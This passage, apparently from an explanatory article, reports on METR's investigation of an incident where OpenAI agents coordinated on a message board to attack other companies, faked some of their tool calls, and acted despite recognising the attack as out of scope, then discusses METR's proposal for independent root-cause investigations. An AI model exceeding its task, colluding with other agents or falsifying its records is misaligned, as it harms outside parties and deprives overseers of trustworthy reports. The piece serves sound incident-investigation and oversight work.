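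The team received much of the data late. It started with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, and got the full board late on the last day of the first visit, which was meant to be the only one. By the second visit it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to hold only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit the team received nearly all the rest, which was found with a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

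METR's team discovered only on its third visit that agents had successfully faked some of their tool calls. If it had stopped after the planned two days, it could have accepted false entries as true. An investigator should ask early how the records were selected, and test how much they cover before drawing conclusions from them. METR did both, and OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back when the records turned out to cover too little.

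The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was sensible for a model that had attacked other companies, but it ruled out the obvious experiment of giving the model the same task with one sentence of the prompt changed to see whether it still attacked. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations. If that training carried over to the message board, people had shaped the agents' behaviour without ordering any of it, but the investigators weren't permitted to check whether it had.

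The investigation is therefore a good source on what the agents did and how they reasoned, but it provides limited evidence about the people. It can support the statement that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope, but not claims about who at OpenAI chose the safeguards or whether they had good reason to.

An outside group that takes no fee avoids one conflict of interest, but it still has a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited again. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage developers from opening up after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure helps, but readers can't check which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

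### Investigating causes as a matter of routine

In July, before the OpenAI visits began, METR made a more ambitious proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would keep a systematic log of cases in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what happened, whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also ask whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address it.

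To check how far people directed an agent, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see what changed. At OpenAI, the team had most of the transcripts and some of the interviews, but nothing else.

The main argument for going this far is that people can't tell what caused a bad action from the action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour by models have mostly found benign explanations, such as a misunderstanding. The case described earlier, in which Anthropic wrongly told its models they had no internet access, partly fits that pattern. Without the follow-up, a company might retrain a model that had only acted on false information, or rewrite a prompt when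 the training was at fault.

The most practical objection to full investigations is the time, money and staff they require. METR estimates that one could take weeks or months. An earlier METR report documented 44 incidents across several developers. If investigating each one took as much computing as the six days at OpenAI, the total would be about $18 million. Most would need far less, and large AI companies could afford even that sum. Experienced investigators are harder to find, and the Hugging Face case took three of them away from other work for most of August. It makes sense to log everything and reserve deep investigations for a few cases.

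Developers will also object to showing outsiders their training data, which is among their most valuable secrets. Confidential access with limited publication is a workable compromise, as it was for the transcripts. Preserving a dangerous model so that outsiders can experiment on it is also risky, but a developer could keep it on an isolated machine and let investigators submit tests without handling the model.

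The hardest problem with the proposal is that investigators need the company's invitation. A company that discloses an incident and lets them in gets a critical report it could have avoided by keeping quiet. A law could change that by requiring developers to report serious incidents and giving investigators a right to the evidence, as many countries do for plane crashes. Companies might then write less down, so the law would also have to require them to keep records.

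METR suggests narrower first investigations that would give the public the basic facts sooner. Within days of an incident, a developer could usually publish the task it gave the agent, the approval settings, and when people received alerts and acted on them.
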